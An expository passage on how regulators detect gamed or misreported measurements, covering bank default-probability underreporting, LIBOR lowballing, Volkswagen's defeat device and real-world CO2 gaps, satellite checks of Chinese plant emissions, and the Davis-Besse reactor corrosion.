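The two studies disagree on one point. Behn and colleagues found the worst underreporting among safe borrowers and attributed it to the shape of the capital formula. Plosser and Santos found that the link with weak capital was strongest for risky borrowers and attributed it to the same formula, arguing that a bank has to cut a risky borrower's PD by more to save a given amount of capital. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring differences in percentage points, which tend to be larger when the PD is large. Still, if the same formula can explain opposite patterns, neither pattern is very strong evidence of motive. The same-company comparison and the link with capital are stronger evidence.

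Banks can also disagree about a borrower's default risk for innocent reasons. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such disagreement to differences in credit models and access to private information, as well as to incentives. For example, a bank that has handled a company's payroll for twenty years may know something about the company that the rest of the syndicate doesn't.

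### Relative and absolute bias

The two checks measure different kinds of error. Write bank i's estimate for borrower j as

rᵢⱼ = pⱼ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where pⱼ is the true probability, bᵢ is the bank's habitual bias and eᵢⱼ is random error. Subtracting one bank's estimate from another's for the same borrower gives

r₁ⱼ − r₂ⱼ = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ⱼ − e₂ⱼ)

The unknown pⱼ has dropped out. Averaged over enough shared borrowers, the difference reveals the *relative bias*, b₁ − b₂, as soon as the reports arrive. But adding the same amount to both biases changes nothing, so the comparison can't reveal the *absolute bias*, bᵢ itself. Here is an invented case in which the true probability is 2%:

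| | Estimate | Distance from median | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.9% | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Bank B | 1.4% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Bank C | 1.7% | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Bank C is also underreporting, even though it looks cautious. Plosser and Santos state that they measured bias relative to other banks, not accuracy. Their average loan had only 2.4 reporting banks. With two banks, the median is the midpoint of their estimates, so even identifying which bank is biased relative to the other requires a bank's record across many loans.

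Only actual defaults can reveal whether a bank's estimates are biased in absolute terms, and these take time to observe and vary by chance. Suppose a bank reports an average probability of default of 1.8% on 1,000 loans when the true figure is 2.6%, roughly the size of the error in Germany. If 1.8% were correct and defaults were independent, the observed rate would fall between about 1.0% and 2.6% in 95% of years. The true rate is at the top of that range, so the bank has about an even chance of passing its yearly test. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the test even weaker.

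Now suppose that two honest banks' estimates for the same borrower typically differ by two percentage points (one standard deviation). Across 25 shared borrowers, the average difference has a margin of error of just under 0.8 points. If the other bank is honest, this comparison detects a 0.8-point bias about as well as tracking 1,000 loans for a year.

The check itself could make that proviso fail. Plosser and Santos warn that if supervisors formally compare banks, each bank may start reporting what it expects the others to report. The comparison would then show less relative bias, even though the estimates would be no more accurate and might be less so.

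### From checking the models to capping them

Supervisors acted on the disagreement. In 2013, the Basel Committee reported on an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. According to *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), 22 of the banks came within one percentage point of a 10% benchmark capital ratio, while modeling differences could move the outliers by up to two points. The European Central Bank reviewed banks' models from 2016 to 2021. The review produced over 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12% for the models concerned.

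The Basel Committee had meanwhile agreed in 2017 on the *output floor*, which limits how much a bank can gain from its models:

risk-weighted assets = max(own calculation, 72.5% × standard calculation)

In the Committee's own example, a bank's models give 76 and the standard rules give 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so the bank must use 101.5. At a ratio of 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08. (The standard rules alone would have required 11.2.)

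A PD floor limits banks' incentive to understate risk but doesn't detect when they do. Once a bank has reached the floor, reporting a lower PD saves no more capital, but above the floor the incentive remains. The floor also applies equally to a bank with truly safe loans and a bank that lies about risky ones. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, argues that such limits could backfire. In his model, a limit that stops safe banks from lending raises interest rates, which gives riskier banks more reason to choose an optimistic model and lend more.

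Colliard would rather penalize a bank when its losses are improbably large given its own model. Regulators already do something similar for trading losses, where they can compare forecasts with outcomes every day. Credit models are much harder to test because they usually forecast a year ahead and defaults are rare. Penalties imposed after a loss can also come too late, since a bank whose model was wrong about a catastrophe may have failed by the time anyone can prove it.

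As of December 2026, the floor's future differs by region. EU law set it at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. But in July the European Commission promised proposals to reform it. Its financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, played down the idea of scrapping the floor and hinted at more temporary relief, according to The Business Times' *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US*. She argued that the floor is hard on European lenders because so many companies there have no credit rating and depend on banks. The European Central Bank's supervisors support the floor. Berrigan (2026), a senior Commission official, has confirmed that the proposals are due in the first quarter of 2027.

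Britain intends to start in January 2027 and reach the full floor by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). US regulators instead proposed in March 2026 to end the largest banks' use of internal models for credit risk, as the law firm Orrick (2026) explains, which would leave a floor with little effect. The Federal Reserve expects to vote on the final rules this month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026). Arnal and Lannoo argue that the American plan does not justify weakening Europe's floor, since American banks would lose the models that the floor is meant to restrain.

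### LIBOR, a rate made of statements

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. In 2008, sixteen banks on the US dollar panel stated each working day the rate at which they could borrow just before 11 a.m., but they did not have to base their answers on actual loans. The British Bankers' Association, the trade body in charge, had the four highest and four lowest answers discarded and published the average of the other eight.

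A single bank could still move the rate even though the highest and lowest answers were discarded. Suppose the sixteen honest answers run from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, its answer is discarded, but 3.04% moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 3.075%. On derivatives covering $10 billion for three months, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

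Traders who held such positions wanted the rate nudged up on some days and down on others. The financial crisis added a separate motive, which only pushed answers down. The association published each bank's answer under its name, so a bank that admitted to paying more than its rivals to borrow risked looking as if it was in trouble. Bankers called the resulting underreporting "lowballing".

### The comparisons of 2008

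In April 2008, Scott Peng, an analyst at Citigroup, compared LIBOR with the rates that banks were paying in the Federal Reserve's emergency loan auctions. Banks had to post collateral for those loans, so the rates should have been lower than LIBOR, which is a rate for unsecured borrowing, but they were higher. Peng estimated that LIBOR might be 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points too low. After The Wall Street Journal reported bankers' doubts about LIBOR on April 16 and the British Bankers' Association promised to look into them, three-month dollar LIBOR rose by more than 0.15 percentage points in two days.

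On May 29, the Journal's Carrick Mollenkamp and Mark Whitehouse compared the banks' LIBOR answers with the prices of *credit default swaps*, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. If insuring a loan to a bank costs 1% a year, a lender should want roughly 1 percentage point more than the rate on a riskless loan. By this measure, Citigroup's answers had been about 0.87 percentage points too low on average since late January. Several other banks' answers were also well below the rates implied by their swap prices. The answers were also suspiciously alike, although swap prices differed sharply from bank to bank.

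None of this proved that anyone had lied. Insurance prices reflect the risk that the insurer fails, and they can jump when frightened investors rush to buy cover. Many of the contracts ran for years, while the LIBOR loans in question lasted three months. A bank with plenty of deposits could also truthfully say that it did not need to borrow at a panic price.

Respected institutions found the innocent explanations convincing. In March 2008, Jacob Gyntelberg and Philip Wooldridge of the Bank for International Settlements attributed the divergence mainly to poor market liquidity and differences in how the benchmarks worked. In October, the International Monetary Fund judged that dollar LIBOR still accurately measured a typical creditworthy bank's borrowing costs. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues ran statistical screens that year, comparing LIBOR with other short-term rates and individual banks'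 answers with insurance prices. They found odd patterns in some banks' answers, but concluded that the evidence didn't fit an effective manipulation of LIBOR's overall level.

Market stress alone can separate two rates that used to move together. Before August 2007, three-month dollar LIBOR was usually about 0.1 percentage points above the overnight index swap rate, which reflects expected central bank policy and carries little credit risk. In October 2008 the difference passed 3.6 points. Banks really were afraid to lend to one another, and any that understated their borrowing costs would have made the difference smaller. A screen that treated any unusual gap as fraud would have given its strongest signal when a real panic was widening the gap. A gap between two rates is a good reason to ask for a bank's records, but it can't show whether the bank misreported its rate.

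Comparing the panel banks with one another worked no better. Barclays gave some of the highest answers in late 2007, and after these attracted unwelcome press attention, managers told staff to lower them. Like Bank C in the invented table, Barclays could look candid beside its rivals and still be reporting too low a rate. The comparisons were also too coarse to detect the traders' nudges of one hundredth of a percentage point, since the method's innocent errors may be twenty times as large.

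### What officials knew, and when

Officials also had evidence beyond the statistics. On April 11, 2008, a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was not posting an honest rate. On June 1, the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, sent the governor of the Bank of England, Mervyn King, a list of suggested reforms, including removing the incentive to misreport. The British Bankers' Association, whose members included the panel banks, carried out a review and left the basic method in place. Britain's Financial Services Authority later searched its own files and found 26 communications that referred directly to lowballing.

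American derivatives regulators began asking questions in 2008, but the first penalty came in June 2012, when Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities. The decisive evidence was emails and chat messages in which traders asked for particular rates. Some of these requests dated from 2005, about three years before the public comparisons of 2008, which didn't detect that part of the scheme.

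The traders' messages did not settle what counted as a false LIBOR submission. In 2022, an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, because prosecutors had shown that traders influenced the bank's submissions but not that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, because the judge had wrongly stopped the jury from deciding whether his submissions were genuine. The court added that there had been ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted him.

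Regulators eventually stopped relying on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. The dollar LIBOR panel made its last submissions in June 2023, and most new dollar contracts now use a rate calculated from actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. A bank can't lower that rate by underreporting its borrowing costs in a survey. But the new rate leaves out most of the extra interest that banks demand when they don't trust one another, which LIBOR was meant to capture.

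## A measurement the maker cannot tune: vehicle emissions on the road

Anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust emissions directly, unlike a company's chance of default. But emissions depend on how the car is driven, so regulators have to standardize the driving to compare models. For years Europe did this with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The car covered 11 kilometers at an average of about 34 km/h, with one short burst at 120 km/h.

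The test produced a figure for carbon dioxide (CO2), which depends almost entirely on the fuel burned, and another for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Both were proxies for what the car would emit on the road. A great deal of money came to depend on the CO2 figure after 2009, when the EU adopted limits for each maker's average. A maker that exceeds its target pays €95 for each excess gram per kilometer, multiplied by the number of new cars it registers that year, according to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*. For a maker that registers a million cars, an excess of five grams per kilometer costs €475 million.

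### The slow widening of the fuel gap

Since the driving cycle never changed, engineers could lawfully design for it. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the test, so a system that switches off the engine when the car stops saved more fuel in the laboratory than on a motorway. The rules also let makers test in a warm room, start with a full battery and declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the measured one.

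The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. It found that new cars emitted 8% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and 38% more in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *From Laboratory to Road*. The gap later reached a record 42%, as carsales reported in *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens*, then fell to 39% in 2017. By then its data covered 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries.

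Over the same period, according to ICCT's *From laboratory to road*, the official average fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometer. Adding the gap back gives about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of only 10%.

A newer series starts lower because it relies on a single German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses this data to put the gap at 4% in 2001 and about 37% at its peak in 2016. Most cars on the site are private, and earlier ICCT work found that the gap is about eight points larger for company cars. The two series therefore differ in the level of the gap, but both show it growing by more than 30 points.

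The growth of the gap points to a problem with the test. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment strongly affect fuel use. These factors would produce a gap even if every maker were scrupulous. But to account for most of the increase, drivers would have had to become far more wasteful in fifteen years, and there is little sign that they did.

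The ICCT has published its comparisons since 2012, so this gap had been public for about five years when the EU began replacing the test in 2017.

### Three diesel cars in California

Volkswagen's case concerned NOx, and the company broke the law. Measurements on European roads had found diesel cars emitting a lot of NOx, and ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The plan was to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research center at West Virginia University that did the work. The people who caught Volkswagen were not looking for fraud. The center proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received roughly $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

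The resulting study was Thompson, Carder and colleagues' *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The team fitted two Volkswagens and a BMW X5 with portable equipment that sampled the exhaust while the cars were moving. They drove the cars on set routes in California chosen to cover a range of driving conditions. According to ICCT, one car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three cars also underwent laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

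On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for NOx and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both Volkswagens passed in the California laboratory. The BMW's road emissions were on average at or below the limit, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. This result made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation and showed that a diesel car could meet the American limit in ordinary driving.

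| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–May 2013 | The university tests the three cars |
| Spring 2014 | The team presents its results in San Diego, with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the audience, and delivers its report |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen announces a voluntary recall |
| September 3, 2015 | Volkswagen engineers admit to California's regulator that the cars contain a "defeat device" |
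| September 18, 2015 | The EPA issues a public notice of violation |

Volkswagen's admission came about 28 months after the measurements and 16 months after the report. The company spent much of the time after the report blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. California's regulator tested recalled cars and found that the repair had done little. The regulator and the EPA made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and the admission followed. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

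Volkswagen had been selling cars with the device in the United States since the 2009 model year, long before the study. Regulators had also seen similar devices before. In 1998, members of the same university center helped expose them in Caterpillar and Cummins truck engines.

### Why repeating the laboratory test would not have helped

The software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the length of the run and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, a car's wheels turn while nobody steers. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. Otherwise, it cut them back.

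Repeating the laboratory test would have given a more precise estimate of the car's emissions on the rollers, but it could not have revealed the gap between laboratory and road emissions, however many times it was run, because laboratory runs provide no information about emissions on the road.

The back-checks that worked in Gujarat would not have caught Volkswagen either. An inspector could have picked cars at random, without warning, and had independent testers check them in a laboratory, and the cars would still have passed. California's regulator came close to doing this when it tested the university's cars in its own laboratory. No one had to bribe an auditor or invent a reading, because each laboratory reading was correct.

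The road test was independent because Volkswagen had no say in the route, the speed or the choice of cars, and its software treated the trips as ordinary driving. The university also had nothing to gain from a low reading. (ICCT, if anything, had hoped for one.)

Road test results vary from trip to trip with hills, traffic and weather, which was the reason for using a laboratory in the first place. An excess of 15 times the limit is far too large for a steep hill or a traffic jam to explain, but the driver could easily account for an excess of 15% on one trip, so detecting the fuel gap requires testing many cars.

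Three cars are also too few to show how widespread a problem is. In October 2014, almost a year before the scandal, ICCT (2014) combined the American results with road data on other diesel cars. The 15 cars made 97 trips covering 6,400 kilometers and emitted, on average, about seven times the European NOx limit. The high average didn't mean that every maker had copied Volkswagen. Many cars reduced their emission controls in cool weather. Makers defended this under an exception for protecting the engine, but the EU's highest court later interpreted that exception much more narrowly.

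### Road tests in law and fuel meters in cars

European officials were already drafting an on-road test before the scandal. All but one of the parties that gave ICCT its European data belonged to the working group drafting the test. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as a laboratory test. The road limit for NOx was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the EU later tightened it to 1.43 times.

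In the same month, the EU began replacing the old driving cycle for CO2 with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a longer and faster laboratory test. Díaz and colleagues found that cars registered in 2018 emitted 30% more than their official figure if it came from the old test, but about 8% more if it came from the new one. The drivers in both groups used the same website in the same year, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests.

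The EU also put a measuring device in the car. Since 2021, new cars with an engine have had to carry a meter that records the total fuel used and distance driven. The European Environment Agency publishes the readings, and the difference between them and the WLTP values is its official "real-world gap". Díaz and colleagues analyzed readings from 7.8 million cars:

| First registered | Petrol | Diesel | Plug-in hybrid, petrol | Plug-in hybrid, diesel |
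|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17.8% | 17.5% | 257% | 370% |
| 2022 | 18.2% | 18.5% | 318% | 427% |
| 2023 | 19.4% | 18.5% | 387% | 736% |

Each percentage is the excess over the official figure, so 387% means almost five times as much CO2. The petrol and diesel columns include hybrids that don't plug in. In September 2026, the European Environment Agency (2026) released the next batch of data, which extends to cars registered in 2024. From this data, the campaign group Transport & Environment calculated in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometer on the road, six times the official 24.

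Even a sample with millions of readings can mislead if the cars aren't representative. In its first report, the European Commission used data from 617,194 cars, about 7% of those registered in 2021, and estimated the petrol gap at 23.7%, a figure that CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* repeated. Once the data covered about 40% of that year's cars, the estimate dropped to around 18%. The early sample wasn't random, because data reach the authorities sooner from cars that transmit wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues suspect that expensive models are overrepresented among these cars.

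The readings also allow a check on the policy as a whole. From 2018 to 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while their estimated road emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the road figure by 1%. Nearly all the reduction on the road came from people buying zero-emission cars, but a regulator who looked only at the test results would have credited much of it to better engines.

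### The plug-in hybrid assumption

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or on its engine, so its official figure depends on an assumption about its owner. In simplified form,

official CO2 = u · E₁ + (1 − u) · E₂

where E₁ is emissions while the car is drawing down its battery, E₂ is emissions once the battery is flat, and u, the *utility factor*, is the assumed share of driving done in the first mode. The rules set u from the car's electric range.

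A car might emit nothing on its battery and 145 grams per kilometer on its engine. If u is 80%, its official figure is 29 grams. If the owner drives only 20% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 116. These shares are close to what ICCT found in another analysis of the meter data, according to Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*. In 2023, the average official figure was 29 grams, and the average on the road was about 134. The road figure is higher than in the example partly because the engine often starts when the electric motor is too weak for the speed or the hill.

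More accurate laboratory tests wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from a guess about people's habits. A maker can raise u by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not anyone charges it. An employee whose company pays for petrol has little reason to plug in. According to T&E, the average electric range grew by 25% from cars registered in 2021 to those registered in 2023, yet emissions on the road rose by 5%.

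Plug-in hybrids still save some CO2. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), from the Commission's research center, estimates average road emissions of 131 grams for petrol plug-ins and 166 for ordinary petrol cars. The saving is about a fifth, far less than the official figures imply.

The EU is lowering the assumed electric share in two steps, the first from 2025 and the second due in 2027. According to T&E, the carmakers' association, ACEA, has been lobbying to cancel the second step.

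### Have makers begun to tune for the new tests?

Makers of plug-in hybrids have clearly adjusted to the formula. T&E's *Still smoking* (2026) reports that in models upgraded after the first correction, longer electric range offset three quarters of the resulting rise in official CO2. T&E presents this as evidence that makers can improve their cars, and a longer range may be a real improvement if people charge more often. The cars registered in 2021–2023 give reason to doubt that. Within a few years, fuel-meter readings from the upgraded models should show whether the longer range is a real improvement.

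The evidence for ordinary cars is weaker. In the drivers' logs, the gap under the new test grew from about 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2023, then appeared to level off in 2024. It grew by less than one percentage point a year, compared with more than two under the old test. Some of this growth may come from earlier tuning in the opposite direction, to raise test results. The EU intended to set later targets as percentage cuts from makers' results under the new test, so higher starting figures would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018, the Commission reported signs that some makers were inflating their results, for example by starting tests with a depleted battery. If so, the first gaps were artificially small and would have grown as the inflation stopped.

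National authorities now also have to test cars already in use and look for strategies that artificially improve the official result. In April 2026, the Swedish transport authority concluded that one maker's cars emitted six grams per kilometer more than their certificates stated. The maker did not appeal the finding, which doesn't establish intent. The Commission then added the six grams to every car in that group registered in 2024 (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907*, 2026). For a maker already above its target, this correction, which came from checking real cars, adds €570 per car to the fine.

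The fuel meters are less independent than they look, because makers build them and supplied all the readings that Díaz and colleagues used. Makers must, however, demonstrate the meters' accuracy to the authorities. Since 2023, national authorities have also collected readings at vehicle inspections if the owner consents, and the newest dataset includes data from 22 countries. At present a maker gains little by making its meters read low, because the readings don't affect its target. That could change, as the Commission must assess a mechanism that from 2030 would adjust each maker's results for a growing gap. Díaz and colleagues want it to start as early as 2027.

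Once makers stand to lose money over the meter readings, the readings will need an independent check. Drivers' fuel logs could provide one, because makers don't control the pumps at filling stations. So far the meters show a gap five to seven points larger than the logs do, whereas meters that read low would be expected to show a smaller one. Company cars probably explain most of the difference. If the meter readings later fell toward or below the logs while the mix of cars stayed the same, regulators would have reason to inspect the meters.

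### Satellites over Chinese power plants

A measurement can also come from outside the optimizer's property. Chinese coal power plants have monitors in their smokestacks that send the authorities readings of sulfur dioxide, a pollutant that causes acid rain. Tighter limits took effect for existing plants in July 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements of the air above the plants.

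After the deadline, the concentrations reported by the monitors fell by 13.9%. The satellite measurements fell by about half as much on average. This gap could arise even if the plants reported honestly, because a satellite also picks up sulfur dioxide from nearby factories and home heating. If a plant produces half of the sulfur dioxide over its area and cuts its own emissions by 13.9%, the satellite should register a fall of about 7%. A plant could also emit cleaner smoke while burning more coal, which would lower the concentration at the monitor but hardly change the total emitted.

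The differences between regions are more suspicious. MIT Technology Review's *Smog patrol* reports that the study found no evidence that the two measurements corresponded in the "key regions", where the limit was strictest at 50 milligrams per cubic meter. They did correspond in regions with looser limits. Karplus and colleagues suggest that the pressure to comply may have led some managers to falsify or leave out data. That fits the pattern, since plants facing the strictest limit had the strongest incentive to misreport. But the key regions are also densely industrial, so power plants may account for a smaller share of the pollution the satellite detects there, which would make a real reduction harder to see.

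A plant manager can tamper with a sensor in the chimney but not with a satellite. Satellite measurements are blurrier, though, so inspectors can use them to choose which regions to visit first but not to prove that a particular plant broke the rules.

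## Indicators reported by the operator: Davis-Besse and Texas City

The steel of a nuclear reactor sits under insulation inside a sealed building, so satellites cannot show whether it is sound. Workers can examine it closely only when the reactor is off, which may happen only about every two years. The rest of the time, the regulator depends on indirect signs, many of them from the company that runs the plant.

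In April 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began grading reactors under the Reactor Oversight Process. Operators report nearly 20 indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the amount of coolant leaking. NRC inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time, add their own findings. The NRC gives each indicator and finding a color, from green for very low risk through white and yellow to red.

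The colors determine how closely the NRC looks at a plant. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a 2011 review by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a table with five columns. A plant with only green results stays in the first column and gets the standard inspections. Worse results move it to the right, where the NRC inspects more, and a plant in the last column has to shut down.

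This saves inspectors for the plants that seem to need them, and it can work well. At Palo Verde in Arizona, the owner dismissed the first poor results as isolated events, but the extra inspections that followed found several more, and the owner eventually replaced the senior managers. But a good grade can also sustain itself, because it leads to fewer inspections, which produce fewer findings, which keeps the grade good. The operators' own indicators are unlikely to interrupt this cycle, since they were green more than 99% of the time, according to a 2006 government investigation that UCS cites.

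### The hole in the lid

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

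*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), reports that an NRC team concluded the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. Throughout that time, the NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. After the color system began, Davis-Besse received only green. UCS points out that in April 2002, weeks after workers found the hole, the NRC's assessment of the previous year still put the plant among the best in the country.

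GAO found that the NRC had known of several signs of trouble:

| Sign | Before mid-1998 | Afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from unknown sources, gallons per minute | 0.06 or less | 0.15–0.25 after a repair in 1999 | Below the limit of 1 |
| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times from late 1998 to May 2001 | FirstEnergy made it routine maintenance |
| Radiation monitor filters | Changed about monthly | Clogged hundreds of times by 2002, and rust found in 1999 | NRC reports called it a "distraction to plant personnel" |
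| Deposits on the lid | | Photographs from 2000 show rust-colored boric acid | Inspectors assumed FirstEnergy would clean it off |

FirstEnergy stopped cleaning the coolers in May 2001, so anyone who tracked only the number of cleanings would have thought the problem had gone away. But when the plant shut down in February 2002, workers removed fifteen five-gallon buckets of boric acid from the coolers.

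### Why nobody raised the alarm

The NRC judged the leak rate against a fixed limit of 1 gallon per minute, set in 1973 to reflect what instruments could measure at the time. The plant was leaking 0.25 gallons per minute, a quarter of the limit but four times its earlier rate. FirstEnergy later estimated that the tube beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit. Any leak through the vessel or its tubes was illegal, and the plant would have had to shut down within 36 hours of finding one, but the total leak rate couldn't show where the water was coming from.

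By that estimate, the leak rate was also a weaker clue than it seems in hindsight. It had risen by 0.09 to 0.19 gallons per minute, so the tube accounts for between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the increase. The rust was better evidence because it meant that carbon steel was corroding.

A known leak hid the new one. In mid-1998, the leak rate rose to as much as 0.8 gallons per minute, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, and the rate fell to 0.15–0.25. This was a great improvement on 0.8, and an NRC inspection report called the work effective, but the plant was still leaking at least two and a half times as much as before 1998. The boric acid on the lid could also be explained by leaks from joints above it.

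Several inspection reports had mentioned the leakage, boric acid and rust, but from spring 2000 the NRC allowed its reports to discuss only matters of more than minor significance, which excluded leakage below the limit. One inspector at the plant told GAO that he wouldn't have known what rust and boric acid on the lid might mean. A specialist might have known, but the reports no longer mentioned these signs.

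Staffing made this worse. The NRC's own task force, which UCS quotes, found that other plants in the region received priority because Davis-Besse seemed to be doing well, and that inspectors spent significantly fewer hours there in 1999 than at comparable plants. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) concluded that the event was preventable. It also cited tests in which boric acid solutions ate away about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, acid could get through the lid in 20 months, less than the time between refuelings.

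### The postponed inspection

The NRC had another chance in 2001, after workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tubes. The agency ranked the country's reactors by susceptibility to such cracks, with Davis-Besse seventh, and asked the owners of the most susceptible ones to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that nine of the top twelve turned out to have cracks.

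FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refueling in spring 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised on mid-February. It estimated that waiting raised the yearly chance of core damage by 5.4 in 100,000, more than five times the level at which it would normally reject a permanent change to a plant under its guidelines. Officials considered this increase acceptable for a period of seven weeks. They also believed they needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant down.

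By then officials had a good forecast, but they let the plant run anyway, much as OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about a model update in 2025. GAO couldn't judge the decision because the reasoning behind it was so poorly documented.

### Comparing a plant with its own past

GAO recommended that the NRC look for early signs of decline in an operator's *safety culture*, meaning how much priority its people give to safety. Possible indicators included how often the same problem came back and how long repairs took. The NRC disagreed, arguing that such evaluations were subjective and that getting involved in a company's organization would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to monitor trends, not to tell companies how to organize themselves, and noted that regulators in Finland, Canada and Britain already assessed safety culture.

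The NRC has since moved toward GAO's position. Its *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* (2024) lists changes to its safety-culture reviews that should help it notice sooner when an operator stops putting safety first. The NRC also required more thorough examinations of reactor lids, which come closest to measuring the lids' actual condition. France had already required inspectors to remove the insulation and examine the tubes at every refueling. Workers at Davis-Besse had looked through openings of five by seven inches. Mainly to save money, FirstEnergy had spent over a decade putting off a modification that would have given them a better view.

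NRC's *Change Notice 05-003* (2005) made a narrower change to address the fixed limit. Inspectors calculate the average μ and standard deviation σ of a plant's unidentified leakage over the previous three months, then respond if recent readings are unusually high for that plant. The table applies the three triggers to a plant with an average of 0.06 gallons per minute and an invented standard deviation of 0.03. The false-alarm rates assume one reading a day, with independent errors that follow a bell curve.

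| Trigger | Threshold, gallons per minute | False alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine readings in a row above μ | 0.06 | One every 2.8 years |
| Two of three readings above μ + 2σ | 0.12 | One every 2.8 years |
| One reading above μ + 3σ | 0.15 | One every 2 years |

If leakage at this plant jumped to 0.2, the third trigger would respond almost at once. An increase of just 0.025, the estimated leak from the tube at Davis-Besse, would set off the first trigger after about a month on average. The cost is roughly one false alarm a year at each reactor, which seems modest when the first response is to look for a leak. (The triggers only detect that leakage has already changed, unlike the early-warning signals that economists have tried to find before banking crises.)

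But a steady leak becomes part of a three-month baseline within three months, and then it no longer sets off the triggers. The rule might not have helped at Davis-Besse after the 1999 repair, because the faulty valve had presumably kept leakage high in the months before, and a reading of 0.2 would have looked like an improvement. A second baseline from years when the plant was known to be in good condition would have shown that 0.2 was still above normal.

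The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), the guidance in effect since July, still tells inspectors to watch for changes in leakage and compare them with humidity, radiation readings and water collecting in drains. The NRC still relies primarily on indicators reported by operators and supplements them with inspections. Inspectors compare samples of the reported data with plant records, which can catch false figures. At Davis-Besse, this check would have confirmed that leakage was below the limit.

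### Counting injuries at Texas City

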